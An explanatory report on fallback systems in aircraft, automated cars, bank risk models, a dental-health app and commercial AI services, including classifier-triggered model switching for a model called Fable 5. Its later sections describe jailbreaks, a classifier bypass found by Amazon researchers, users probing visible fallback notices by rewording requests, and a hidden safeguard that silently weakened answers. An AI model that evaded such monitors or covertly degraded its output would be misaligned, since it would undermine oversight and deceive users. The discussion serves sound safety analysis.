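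Many of the responses were unnecessary. In a separate test, the detector caught 82% of the abnormal images, but 26% of its alarms were false, meaning it wrongly flagged about 7.5% of the normal images. At 15 images a second, this would average about one false alarm a second, although the false alarms came in bursts when movement blurred the picture. Adding up evidence over several images, as CUSUM does, might have avoided some of them.

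The arm's recovery always ends by running the same control program again. By Amazon's definitions this is a retry, and it cannot correct a flaw in the program. *FrankenBot* (2025) describes a robot that uses a small language model to handle simple faults and a slower process to make a new plan for complex ones. To choose well between them, the robot must identify what went wrong as well as detect the failure. *Fail-RAG* (2026) addresses this earlier step with a language model that identifies failures and suggests their likely causes.

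Graded responses also take time. The arm could safely pause because nothing got worse while it waited. A car at the edge of its recovery region has no time to try a warning first, so its controller must be able to switch straight to the backup.

### Returning to the primary

Many designs never return control to the primary automatically. A drone cannot repack a parachute it has deployed, the taxiing aircraft of Sinha and colleagues stays stopped, and the original Simplex kept a faulty controller off until a person turned it back on. This is safe but can leave a good primary unused, especially if most alarms are false.

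If the system returns to the primary model as soon as the score drops below the threshold, it may switch back and forth. Suppose the lender's stability index reads 0.26, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.24 in successive weeks. With a single threshold of 0.25, the lender would change models four times. The usual remedy is hysteresis, a stricter test for returning to the primary model than for leaving it. If the lender returns to the learned model only when the index falls below 0.15, it would change models once over the same four weeks.

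The cost rule also gives different thresholds for leaving and returning once each handover adds its own loss. In the example with a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 1,000 × p with the primary and 6 with the backup. If a handover adds 2, the operator should leave the primary when 1,000 × p exceeds 8 and return when it drops below 4, which correspond to failure chances of 0.8% and 0.4%. Between these values, the operator should stay with whichever system is running. The gap shrinks if the operator expects conditions to last, because the loss from the handover is then spread over many cases.

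A minimum dwell time adds a second protection by keeping the backup running for a set period, regardless of the score. This matters in control engineering because rapid switching between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. A chatbot service can do the same by keeping the rest of a conversation on the backup model.

Neither protection shows that the primary has recovered. While the backup is in control, the primary makes no decisions, so it makes no visible mistakes. The operator can collect new evidence by running the primary in shadow mode, in which it proposes actions that nobody carries out. This can take a long time, because an operator needs about 3,000 cases in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases. Some results will also be missing. If the scorecard rejects an applicant whom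 the learned model would have accepted, the lender never finds out whether that person would have repaid.

The monitor also has to restart. After an alarm at $100, the gambler must begin again with $1, or the alarm would never stop. Each restart adds up to a 1% chance of a false alarm, so the 1% limit now applies to each period of service rather than to the system's whole life.

The primary may make the same mistake again if the conditions that caused the alarm return. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, therefore retrain the primary, a neural network, while the backup is in control. At each step, the network proposes an action, and the software simulates what would have happened next. If the action would have triggered a switch, the network receives a large penalty. Otherwise, it receives a score for how well the action serves the task. The researchers chose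 not to train the network to copy the backup, because it might then perform no better than the backup.

A side experiment with a simulated pendulum compared two ways of learning from unsafe actions. When the software replaced each unsafe action with the backup's safe one and trained the network on that, the network still proposed unsafe actions in all 1,000 test runs. When the software instead penalised the network's own unsafe actions, the network proposed none.

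Phan and colleagues use two rules for returning control to the primary, both stricter than the test for switching to the backup. One simulates the primary for several steps and returns control if the primary would not trigger another switch. The other requires a margin of distance. Their main test used a small simulated rover that had to reach a target among obstacles. At its full speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover switches to the backup if the next step would bring it within 0.41 m of an obstacle. The primary gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The rover needs at least five time steps to cover the extra 0.4 m, so it cannot switch to the backup again immediately.

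The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 rover runs, which gave the network about 71,000 rounds of retraining. The researchers then tested the network without the backup from 1,000 starting points.

| | Before retraining | After 50,000 rounds | After 71,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have triggered a switch | 100 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 907 | 970 |

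Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less than retraining, presumably because retraining focused on situations the rover actually met. Partway through, the rover was safer but ran out of time more often.

They also tested a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its backup turns off the pump, because excess insulin can't be removed once it has been given. They deliberately started with a poorly trained network, and the backup had to take over in 250 of the first 400 runs but in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test of 1,000 runs, the original network always reached a state from which the backup could not guarantee safety, and the retrained one never did.

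These results are strong, but the settings were favorable. Both tests used simulations that predicted the effect of each action, and the rover's obstacles stayed in the same places. The switching test also identified every action that would have left the recovery region, so the network could improve only by becoming safer. With a less exact monitor, the same training could teach a primary to avoid alarms without making it safer.

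As in other Simplex designs, the return rule does not affect safety here, because the decision module can always fall back again in time. A lender or an AI company whose monitor misses some failures lacks this protection, so returning too early is a safety risk for them.

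## Backup modes in aircraft, automated cars and bank risk models

Aviation, road-safety and banking authorities have had to write rules for when a backup takes over and who may hand control back. These rules differ largely because the consequences of stopping differ. Unlike an airliner, a car can usually stop somewhere, and a trading desk can carry on as normal while the bank uses a cruder estimate of the desk's risk.

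### Airbus control laws

On an Airbus A330, computers read the pilot's sidestick and decide how far to move the control surfaces, using one of several sets of rules called control laws. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* describes each set. Under normal law, the computers keep the nose between 15 degrees down and 30 degrees up, keep the bank angle below 67 degrees, and limit speed and the load on the airframe. If the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the aircraft reaches the steepest angle to the airflow that the computers allow, which is too shallow to cause a stall.

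If equipment fails, the aircraft drops to a simpler law.

| Law | Examples of triggers on the A330 | What the pilots lose |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate 1 | A fault in one elevator or one air-data unit | Pitch limits and automatic stall protection |
| Alternate 2 | Faults in two air-data units, or both engines flaming out | Bank-angle limits as well, and sometimes the remaining speed protection |
| Direct | Failure of all three primary computers or all three inertial units | All protections, automatic trim and the autopilot |
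| Mechanical backup | A temporary loss of all electrical power | Everything except the trim wheel and the rudder pedals |

All these triggers are equipment faults. The system doesn't check whether normal law is controlling the aircraft well, so the fallback protects against broken parts but not against a flaw in normal law itself.

The simpler control laws are also less conservative than normal law because they let the pilot do more dangerous things. In direct law, the control surfaces follow the stick, so a hard pull can stall the aircraft. The crew are the real backup, and they may have to fly by hand with fewer protections just after an unexpected failure, as the pilots of Air France 447 did in 2009.

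The crew can sometimes restore normal law by resetting a failed computer, following a checklist on the cockpit display. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes an A320 checklist that tells pilots to reset two computers one after the other. Resetting both at once temporarily removes normal law and its protections, so Airbus reworded the checklist to make that mistake less likely.

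Airbus reports that aircraft with these protections have 90% fewer loss-of-control incidents than the previous generation. The two generations may also differ in other ways. The comparison mainly measures the benefit of normal law, so it is better evidence of what pilots lose in a fallback than of how well the fallback works.

Airbus has since made the fallback rarer and safer. One update adds a pitch limit to alternate law. Another keeps the protections of normal law when an A320 loses the function that damps its side-to-side swing. A third calculates a backup airspeed from the wing's angle to the airflow, the aircraft's weight and the load factor. This estimate is accurate only to within 15 knots, but it does not depend on the pressure probes that ice can block. It lets the autopilot stay on even if all three normal sources of airspeed fail.

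### A backup with a record of saves

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16 fighters is a fallback for the pilot, who may become disoriented, fixate on a target or pass out under high g-forces. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system uses the aircraft's position and performance and a stored map of the terrain to predict crashes. If it predicts one, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. This interrupts whatever the pilot was trying to do, but the pilot can override it. The system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft's path is clear of the terrain.

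The designers set the threshold very late. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) explains that Auto GCAS acts only after the point at which a human pilot would have pulled up. An alert pilot should seldom notice it. This leaves a thin margin, which is acceptable only because the prediction is good and the manoeuvre takes little time.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, presumably from an earlier count. One of the 13 was a student who lost consciousness in a hard turn and regained it during the recovery. Cases like this are strong evidence that the system saves pilots, since an unconscious pilot could not have pulled up unaided. The laboratory also estimates that the system can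 prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, so the system could prevent nearly three quarters of those deaths.

Avoiding collisions with the ground suits a fallback unusually well because the terrain is mapped and doesn't move, one manoeuvre works in almost every case, and everyone agrees that a crash is bad. Neither the normal mode nor the backup uses machine learning.

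### Runtime assurance for learned controllers

Engineers would like to use the same arrangement for neural networks that fly aircraft. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), published by the standards body ASTM in 2021, describes how to do this, mainly for uncrewed aircraft. The primary can be any component not developed to aviation's usual standards. The monitor, the switch, the backup and the software that checks incoming data must all meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires. The manufacturer can then revise the primary after certification with less new paperwork.

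ASTM defines where the arrangement offers protection. Let R₁, R₂ and so on be the sets of conditions in which each backup has been shown to work, and M₁, M₂ and so on the sets in which each monitor has been shown to detect trouble. The coverage is then

(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Suppose a drone has one monitor, which works only in daylight, and one backup, a parachute that needs 30 m of height. The coverage is daylight flight above 30 m, and the designer must make sure the drone relies on the system only in those conditions.

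As in Simplex, the trigger threshold lies inside the outer bounds that the aircraft must never cross, far enough to leave time for the whole sequence from sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The monitor may automatically return control to the primary once the primary's behaviour is acceptable again. ASTM leaves the numbers to designers. It requires them to work out the timing, but only recommends that they set an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent rapid switching back and forth.

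At NASA, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a theorem prover to check such numbers. In one of their examples, an AI flies a drone along a corridor and another aircraft approaches head-on. The backup moves the drone sideways. If the two must stay a distance D apart, neither flies faster than V, the drone can accelerate sideways at A and the monitor checks every τ seconds, the backup must take over unless the gap is greater than

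D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

The square root is the time the drone needs to move sideways by D, and 2V is the fastest the two aircraft can approach each other. With D = 50 m, V = 20 m/s, A = 4 m/s² and a check every half second, the threshold is 50 + 40 × (5 + 0.5) = 270 m. The AI gets control back once the other aircraft is more than 50 m behind. For any automatic return, the proof requires that whenever the test for returning control to the AI is met, the test for keeping the AI in control is also met, so the system can't immediately switch to the backup again.

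The proof holds for any network that stays within the speed limit, as long as the monitor has the other aircraft's correct position. Slagel and colleagues do not address the practical difficulties of putting such a system on a real aircraft.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system flight-tested on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The software repeatedly simulates what would happen if a backup manoeuvre began now, and measures how close the aircraft would come to a limit. The pilot's commands pass through unchanged when the margin is large. As the margin shrinks, the software mixes in more of the backup's command, until the backup has full control at the limit. The handover is gradual in both directions, so nobody has to decide when to switch back.

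The team flew 14 test scenarios in five flights, with limits on g-forces, altitude and the area the aircraft could enter. In some, the pilot tried to break the limits, and the system kept the aircraft within them every time. These tests used a human pilot, but the result should carry over to an AI controller because the method does not depend on where the commands come from. However, a learned controller might produce command sequences that no test pilot would think to try.

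Neural networks can fail in odd ways. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reports on an analysis of a collision-avoidance neural network that always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. Cofer's company, Collins Aerospace, has built a demonstration in which a monitor compares such a network's plan with one from a conventional backup planner, and has tested it with a deliberately defective network.

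### What aviation regulators accept

Regulators have not yet turned this work into a settled way to certify such systems. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, these form a generic framework, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to fit it into the rules for each branch of aviation. EASA has also published a draft of its AI concept paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Both the specifications and the draft paper were still proposals when EASA (2026) summarised its position for a conference in September.

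The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024, but it is not a set of certification rules. Grosvenor and colleagues report that the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still developing a joint process standard for learned components in aircraft. In Cofer's outline, developers define the conditions the network is meant for, show that the training data represents them, and then look for unintended behaviour in the trained network. These steps provide assurance before flight, and runtime monitoring supplements them.

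As Grosvenor and colleagues read them, the European, American and joint documents all call for an independent monitor to check a learned component and for a person to be able to override it. The FAA also kept people in charge when it began using a new AI system for airspace management in September 2026. Human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

### Cars and the minimal risk condition

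SAE also publishes J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation and uses "fallback" for the response when the automated system fails or the car leaves the conditions the system was designed for. At Level 3, the backup is a person in the driver's seat, who may look away from the road but must take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help. J3016 defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

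UN Regulation 157, which many countries outside the United States apply, sets rules for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h. When the system reaches its operating limits, it prompts the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the prompt. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, with a target deceleration of no more than 4 m/s².

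At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 m in those 10 seconds and another 160 m while braking, so the system keeps driving for more than half a kilometre after alerting the driver to take over. This works for a foreseeable problem such as the end of the motorway, or for a fault that leaves the car enough working sensors to stay in its lane. It would not work if the system could no longer detect the road at all. The regulation therefore allows the car to start the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure.

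After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the system must switch itself off. The car may not move again without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the next time the car is started. UN members scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation that covers driverless vehicles.

EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets rules for approving driverless vehicles. The vehicle must stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². It may leave this stopped state, called the minimal risk condition, only after its own checks or an operator, on board or remote, have confirmed that the cause of the stop has gone.

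American federal safety standards do not specify how automated cars should fall back. A federal order requires companies to report crashes, and the states decide who may operate these cars. California and Texas, for example, require companies that run driverless cars to certify that the cars can reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails.

"Minimal" means the lowest risk available, which can still be high. Suppose a car stops in a motorway lane just beyond a bend, where the next driver first sees it from 100 m away. That driver is travelling at 130 km/h, takes a second to react and brakes hard, at 7 m/s². Stopping would take about 129 m, so the driver hits the stationary car at roughly 73 km/h. It would have been safer for the first car to drive slowly onto the hard shoulder, provided its sensors still worked well enough to get it there.

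A stopped car can also block a level crossing, a tunnel or an ambulance. Pulling over can do harm if the car has misunderstood its surroundings, as in 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian towards the kerb. Stopping may also cause problems when a whole fleet does it, even if it would be harmless for one car, as Waymo found when a power cut in San Francisco stranded many of its cars at once.

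The best choice thus depends on what has failed and where the car is, which is the information a failing system is most likely to get wrong. The public record does not show how often the choice is right. The American reports count crashes but not the minimal risk manoeuvres that ended safely, so nobody can calculate the fallback's failure rate from them.

### Bank trading desks

Banks must hold capital to absorb losses on their trading. Under the rules of the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, a trading desk may calculate the amount with its own risk model if the supervisor approves. If the model fails either of two tests, the desk must use the standardised approach, a formula in which regulators fix the weights and correlations. The desk keeps trading, but it can no longer use a calculation fitted to its own positions, so it usually has to hold more capital.

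Chapter MAR32 of the Basel rules contains both tests. Backtesting compares the desk's results with the model's daily value at risk, the loss that the desk should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is an exception, and a correct model averages 2.5 exceptions in a year of 250 trading days.

For the bank as a whole, the response is graded. The number of exceptions over the past 12 months sets a multiplier on the capital requirement calculated from the models.

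| Exceptions | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

A single trading desk must switch to the standardised approach if, within 12 months, it has more than 12 exceptions at the 1% level, or more than 30 against a second value at risk that its losses should exceed on 2.5% of days.

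These thresholds strongly favour avoiding false alarms. If exceptions are independent, a correct model lands in the bank-wide amber or red zone about one year in nine, but has only about a two-in-a-million chance of breaching the desk's limit of 12 in a year. If losses exceed a bad model's 1% figure on 3% of days, the model still stays in the green zone in 13% of years and breaches the desk's limit in only 4%. The 2.5% test gives another chance to catch it, but backtesting alone can take a long time to remove a desk's model that is badly wrong.

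The profit-and-loss attribution test checks for a different fault, error caused by the risk model's simplifications, such as treating similar bonds as one. The bank calculates each day's profit or loss twice for the same positions, once with the full pricing models it uses for its accounts and once with the simplified risk model. The test compares the two series over 250 days using two statistics. The Spearman correlation measures how closely the two series agree in ranking the days from worst to best. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If the full models show a loss of over $1 million on 50 days and the risk model shows one on only 15, the gap at that point is 35/250, or 0.14.

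| Zone | Spearman correlation | KS statistic | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | and below 0.09 | The desk uses its model |
| Amber | Any other result | Any other result | The desk uses its model, and the bank pays a surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70 | or above 0.12 | The desk uses the standardised approach |

The desk in the example would be in the red zone whatever its correlation. A well-hedged desk can also fail, because once the large risks cancel out, the remaining profit comes mostly from small differences that the risk model ignores. The two series may then hardly agree.

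The surcharge for amber desks is half their share of the standardised capital, multiplied by the excess of standardised over modelled capital. Suppose the capital for all desks that use models would be $100 million under the standardised approach and $60 million under the models, and amber desks account for 30% of the standardised total. The surcharge is then 0.5 × 0.3 × $40 million, or $6 million.

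A desk in the red zone must reach green, not just amber, and have met the backtesting limits over the past 12 months before it can return to its model. This is hysteresis, since a desk loses its model when the correlation falls below 0.70 and can regain it only when the correlation rises above 0.80. The bank can collect the evidence for a return without using the model to set capital, because market movements don't depend on which method it uses. The lender described earlier cannot collect such evidence about the applicants it rejects using its scorecard.

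Banks must regularly calculate the standardised figure for all desks, including those whose models are working, so the backup gets routine use. Amazon's objection to rarely used backups therefore does not apply.

The Basel Committee introduced the original version of the bank-wide zones in 1996, so they have a longer record than the desk tests. Authorities overrode the trigger in 2020, after a sharp fall in markets early that year led to a burst of exceptions at many banks. The EU changed its law that June so that supervisors could let banks disregard exceptions that did not result from a fault in the model. There was a case for this, because raising capital requirements during a crisis can force banks to sell assets or cut lending, but it also weakened the penalty at the time when the models had performed worst.

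The desk-level tests are too new to have much of a track record. Canada and Japan have applied the new market-risk rules since early 2024, and Switzerland since January 2025. The EU has postponed them to January 2027. The UK chose the same month for most of the rules, but January 2028 for those on internal models. American regulators proposed a version in 2023 and began redrafting it after strong opposition from banks.

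### A fallback that chose at random

A dental-health trial in Los Angeles used a much simpler backup. Its app, Oralytics, used a learning algorithm to decide twice a day whether to send each participant a message encouraging them to brush their teeth. The algorithm updated itself every week using data from connected toothbrushes. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the app's three fallbacks.

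Every morning, the system sent each phone a schedule for the next 70 days, so if the server went down, the phone followed the last schedule it had. If the system could not build a schedule, it decided at random whether to send a message, with a 50% chance each time. If some data was missing or corrupt, the algorithm left that data out of its next update.

All three backups were used during the trial, which had 79 participants and ran from September 2023 to July 2024. The saved schedule covered the most people, with 23 in one two-day outage and 24 in another. The random choice was used in three incidents, which affected one, one and five people.

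A coin toss is a reasonable backup here because neither option can do much harm. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues point out in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) that it preserves the data's scientific value, though it gives up personalisation. Researchers know the probability behind every decision, which they would not if an engineer had improvised. Once the fault was fixed, normal service could resume with the next morning's schedule.

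The record shows that the fallbacks ran when needed, but not how they affected participants' dental health. They also missed another engineering fault, which spoiled the data of seven participants. A sister trial, MiWaves, had a common-cause failure in its pilot when the algorithm and the software that delivered its messages, which shared one computer, ran short of memory and crashed together.

### The EU AI Act

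The EU AI Act brings the idea into general law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, so the lender's learned model would be one. Aircraft come under their own legislation, and EASA's proposed specifications are meant to apply the same requirements to aviation. The Act's requirements were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

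Article 15 uses the word "may", so a backup is one permitted method, not a requirement. A lender's backup could be a scorecard, a second server running the same model, or a plan to stop lending. Article 15 doesn't set a threshold for switching to the backup, a test the backup must pass, or a condition for returning to the primary model, all of which the Basel rules specify for trading desks.

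## Switching to less capable models in commercial AI services

AI companies also switch from one model to another, mostly under rules they wrote themselves. They usually switch because they have doubts about a user's request, so they choose a backup that can do less harm. A bank, by contrast, stops using a risk model because the model itself may be wrong.

Anthropic has documented this approach for Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. It believed the model could seriously help someone plan a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. Anthropic sends flagged requests to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, rather than withholding Fable 5 or making it refuse every request in those fields. It considers this a far better experience for users than a refusal. A small group of organisations that defend important software got the same underlying model without the cybersecurity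 safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

A backup of this kind should give malicious users much less help than the primary does, while giving nearly as much to people whose harmless requests set off the classifier. A refusal withholds help from malicious users, but also from everyone else who set off the classifier. The ideal backup would lack only the dangerous skills, but a model that is worse at attacking software is usually worse at writing it too.

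### The path of a flagged request

Suppose a security engineer using Fable 5 in the Claude app asks for code that exploits a flaw in the company's own server, to convince managers that it needs fixing. Safety classifiers check the request before Fable 5 answers. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers also check everything else the model reads, including saved memories, search results and attached files, so text the user did not write can trigger a switch to another model. The classifiers can also step in after Fable 5 has started its reply.

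A classifier that flags a request usually assigns it to a category. Anthropic's developer guide lists cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and other harms. The engineer's request counts as cybersecurity. Its purpose is defensive, but the same code might work on someone else's server.

The category determines the backup. The table shows the arrangement in autumn 2026.

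| Model the user chose | Cybersecurity | Biology | Frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No switch | No switch |

Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has the same backups for cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Whether a model counts as "less capable" depends on the field. Opus 5 is a backup in biology but needs a backup itself in cybersecurity. Anthropic lets Opus 5 answer biology questions because it is worse than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to serious harm. Opus 5.5 is better at biology than Opus 5, so Anthropic gave it classifiers like Fable 5's. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the private reasoning of Opus 5 or 5.5 and does not send them to another model.

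In the app, Opus 4.8 now answers the engineer's request in the same conversation. The engineer sees a notice that the model has changed and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also refuse. If it answers, the conversation stays with Opus until the engineer switches back to Fable 5. Switching back may trigger the classifier again because the original request is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing the message first.

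Developers who use the models through Anthropic's API, the interface for other companies' software, get a refusal by default and have to opt in to fallback. They can accept the backup Anthropic recommends for each category or name up to three of their own. The response then identifies the model that answered and marks where the backup took over. If the classifier interrupts a reply the user is already reading, the backup continues from the text written so far. If nothing has appeared yet, the backup starts from the beginning. Taking over in the middle of an agent's task is harder, since the agent may already have changed files or sent messages.

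After a conversation on the API falls back to the backup model, Anthropic sends later turns straight to that model for about an hour, which is called sticky routing. Anthropic's servers store a hash, a short code computed from the conversation so far, with the name of the model that answered, and look for a match when the next message arrives. Sticky routing is "best-effort", so developers must be prepared for the conversation to return to Fable 5 sooner.

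Sticky routing works like the minimum dwell time described earlier, but its purpose is to save money. The flagged message remains in the conversation, so the classifier would probably flag it again at every turn, and the developer could pay for a series of failed attempts. Nothing that happens during the hour shows that the request was harmless. But a false alarm affects more than one answer. If the engineer's software later sends a request for spreadsheet help in the same conversation, the weaker model will handle that too.

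### The safety margin

Anthropic's early data at launch showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. Many of these fallbacks were false alarms by design. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to flag some requests it knows are probably harmless. The company calls these requests a safety margin, which it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

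The margin catches dangerous requests that look a little safer than they are. It also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks work only on requests near the boundary, and if the margin is wide, a user who gets slightly past the boundary reaches material that was probably harmless anyway. Under the rule for setting thresholds, a sensitive trigger is reasonable here, because a needless switch gives the user a somewhat worse answer, while a missed dangerous request could contribute to a catastrophe.

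Because malicious users are rare, most flags are bound to be false alarms, as in the earlier threshold example. If one session in 10,000 is malicious and the classifier flags 5% of sessions, at most one flag in 500 is correct. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what share of sessions is really malicious, but surely less than a few per cent of users are planning cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Fallback rates also differ widely between kinds of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. The benchmark tests ordinary technical skill, so programmers could expect many more interruptions than the average for all sessions suggests.

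| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 80.3% |
| Fable 5, with fallback | 84.3% | 80.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | 69.2% |

On SWE-bench Pro, which uses problems from real software projects, the safeguards barely lowered the score. On Terminal-Bench they may have lowered it by 3.7 points. If Fable 5 did as well as Mythos 5 in trials that did not fall back, the whole drop came from the fifth of trials that did, and the success rate in those trials was about 18 points lower. That is more than three times the overall gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. The flagged tasks may be especially hard for Opus 4.8, or it may do worse when it takes over partway through. Chance could also explain much of the difference, because Anthropic ran only 445 trials of Mythos 5.

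Anthropic has since both tightened and loosened the boundary. In late June it added a stricter cybersecurity classifier after researchers at Amazon found a way past the existing one. The new classifier blocks their technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this increase but did not quantify it.

In August, Anthropic relaxed the biology classifier, which had blocked nearly everything in the field at launch. The company had accepted this so people could use Fable 5 for other work while its researchers refined the classifier. It estimates that waiting would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The researchers rewrote the rules for acceptable biology requests, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about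 85%. Fable 5 could now explain a blood test or help a student with genetics, while questions about virology, toxicology or molecule design still went to the backup, which by then was Opus 5.

The size of the reduction implies that Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer most of the biology requests it had been handing over. It does not show how much more accurate the classifier became, because a looser threshold would also have reduced the number. Anthropic checked that the new version generally still caught harmful requests and research that could be used for harm, but did not state in its announcement how often the classifier missed them.

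Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers stop before the model writes anything, but only in categories where it measures few false alarms. As of September 2026, these included biology, AI development and attempts to extract reasoning, but not cybersecurity, which still seems harder to classify accurately.

Professionals can also avoid false alarms by proving who they are. Anthropic runs verification programmes for security teams and life scientists, and gives those it accepts access to models with fewer restrictions. The text of a request often does not show whether its author is attacking a server or defending it. If the author works for a security company, the request is more likely to be defensive, but verification does not protect against a dishonest employee or a stolen account.

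### The dispute over invisible safeguards

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it told users about switches to a less capable model for cybersecurity and biology, but planned to keep one safeguard hidden. This safeguard applied to requests for help building frontier AI models, such as designing specialised chips or the systems that train a model across many computers. Anthropic was concerned that Fable 5 would speed up other developers whose precautions might be weaker. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the developers it most wanted to stop were also the most likely to ignore that ban.

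In the first version of the safeguard, Fable 5 would keep the request, and Anthropic would make the model less effective. The methods included altering the prompt, adding a pattern to the model's internal numbers to steer its behaviour, and adjusting a small number of its parameters. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the system card published on 9 June: "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." The revised card confirms that the original safeguard involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Press coverage described the safeguard as a silent downgrade, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that the program would default to a less capable model, which the first version did not do.

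The distinction matters for safety as well as accuracy. Anthropic had tested Opus 4.8 separately and people were already using it, whereas a deliberately weakened Fable 5 was in effect a new model. Early prototypes of the safeguard made the model fail repeatedly in its reasoning. Anthropic monitored the problem by looking for signs of distress in the model and found no increase in the version it launched. Even so, an operator who weakens the primary model from inside has to test every weakened version, and using a separate backup avoids that work.

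Researchers objected as soon as they noticed the passage in the 319-page card. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to protect its maker's goals. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself, arguing that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work and let everyone else have access, because that would keep the frontier from advancing.

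Anthropic agreed to make the restriction visible but kept it in place. On 10 June it announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 or, on the API, return a reason for the refusal, and it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It published the revised system card the next day. It also gave a new reason for keeping the restriction, which was to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their AI chips.

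One reasonable argument for secrecy is that people trying to evade a classifier can use a visible switch to see when it has caught them, then keep rewording the request until the notice stops appearing. To make up for this, the company may have to widen the safety margin and inconvenience more innocent users. A hidden safeguard can be narrower. Anthropic estimated that this one would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

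But secrecy affects more than that 0.03%. A user who knows that a hidden safeguard exists cannot tell whether a poor answer about chip design is a mistake or was deliberately weakened, so everyone in the field has reason to doubt the answers they get. A user who doesn't realize that an answer was weakened may also rely on it in later work. An engineer who sees that Opus 4.8 wrote the answer can check it more carefully, ask another company's model or report a false alarm. Such reports also help Anthropic find mistakes in its classifiers.

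The case for telling users about a switch seems stronger. Anthropic already told them when it switched models over cybersecurity and biology, where it feared much worse consequences, so it is hard to see why AI development needed more secrecy. A company can also make probing harder without hiding the switch. Anthropic says it charges for some blocked requests in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. It also keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days by default, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

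### Rerouting at OpenAI

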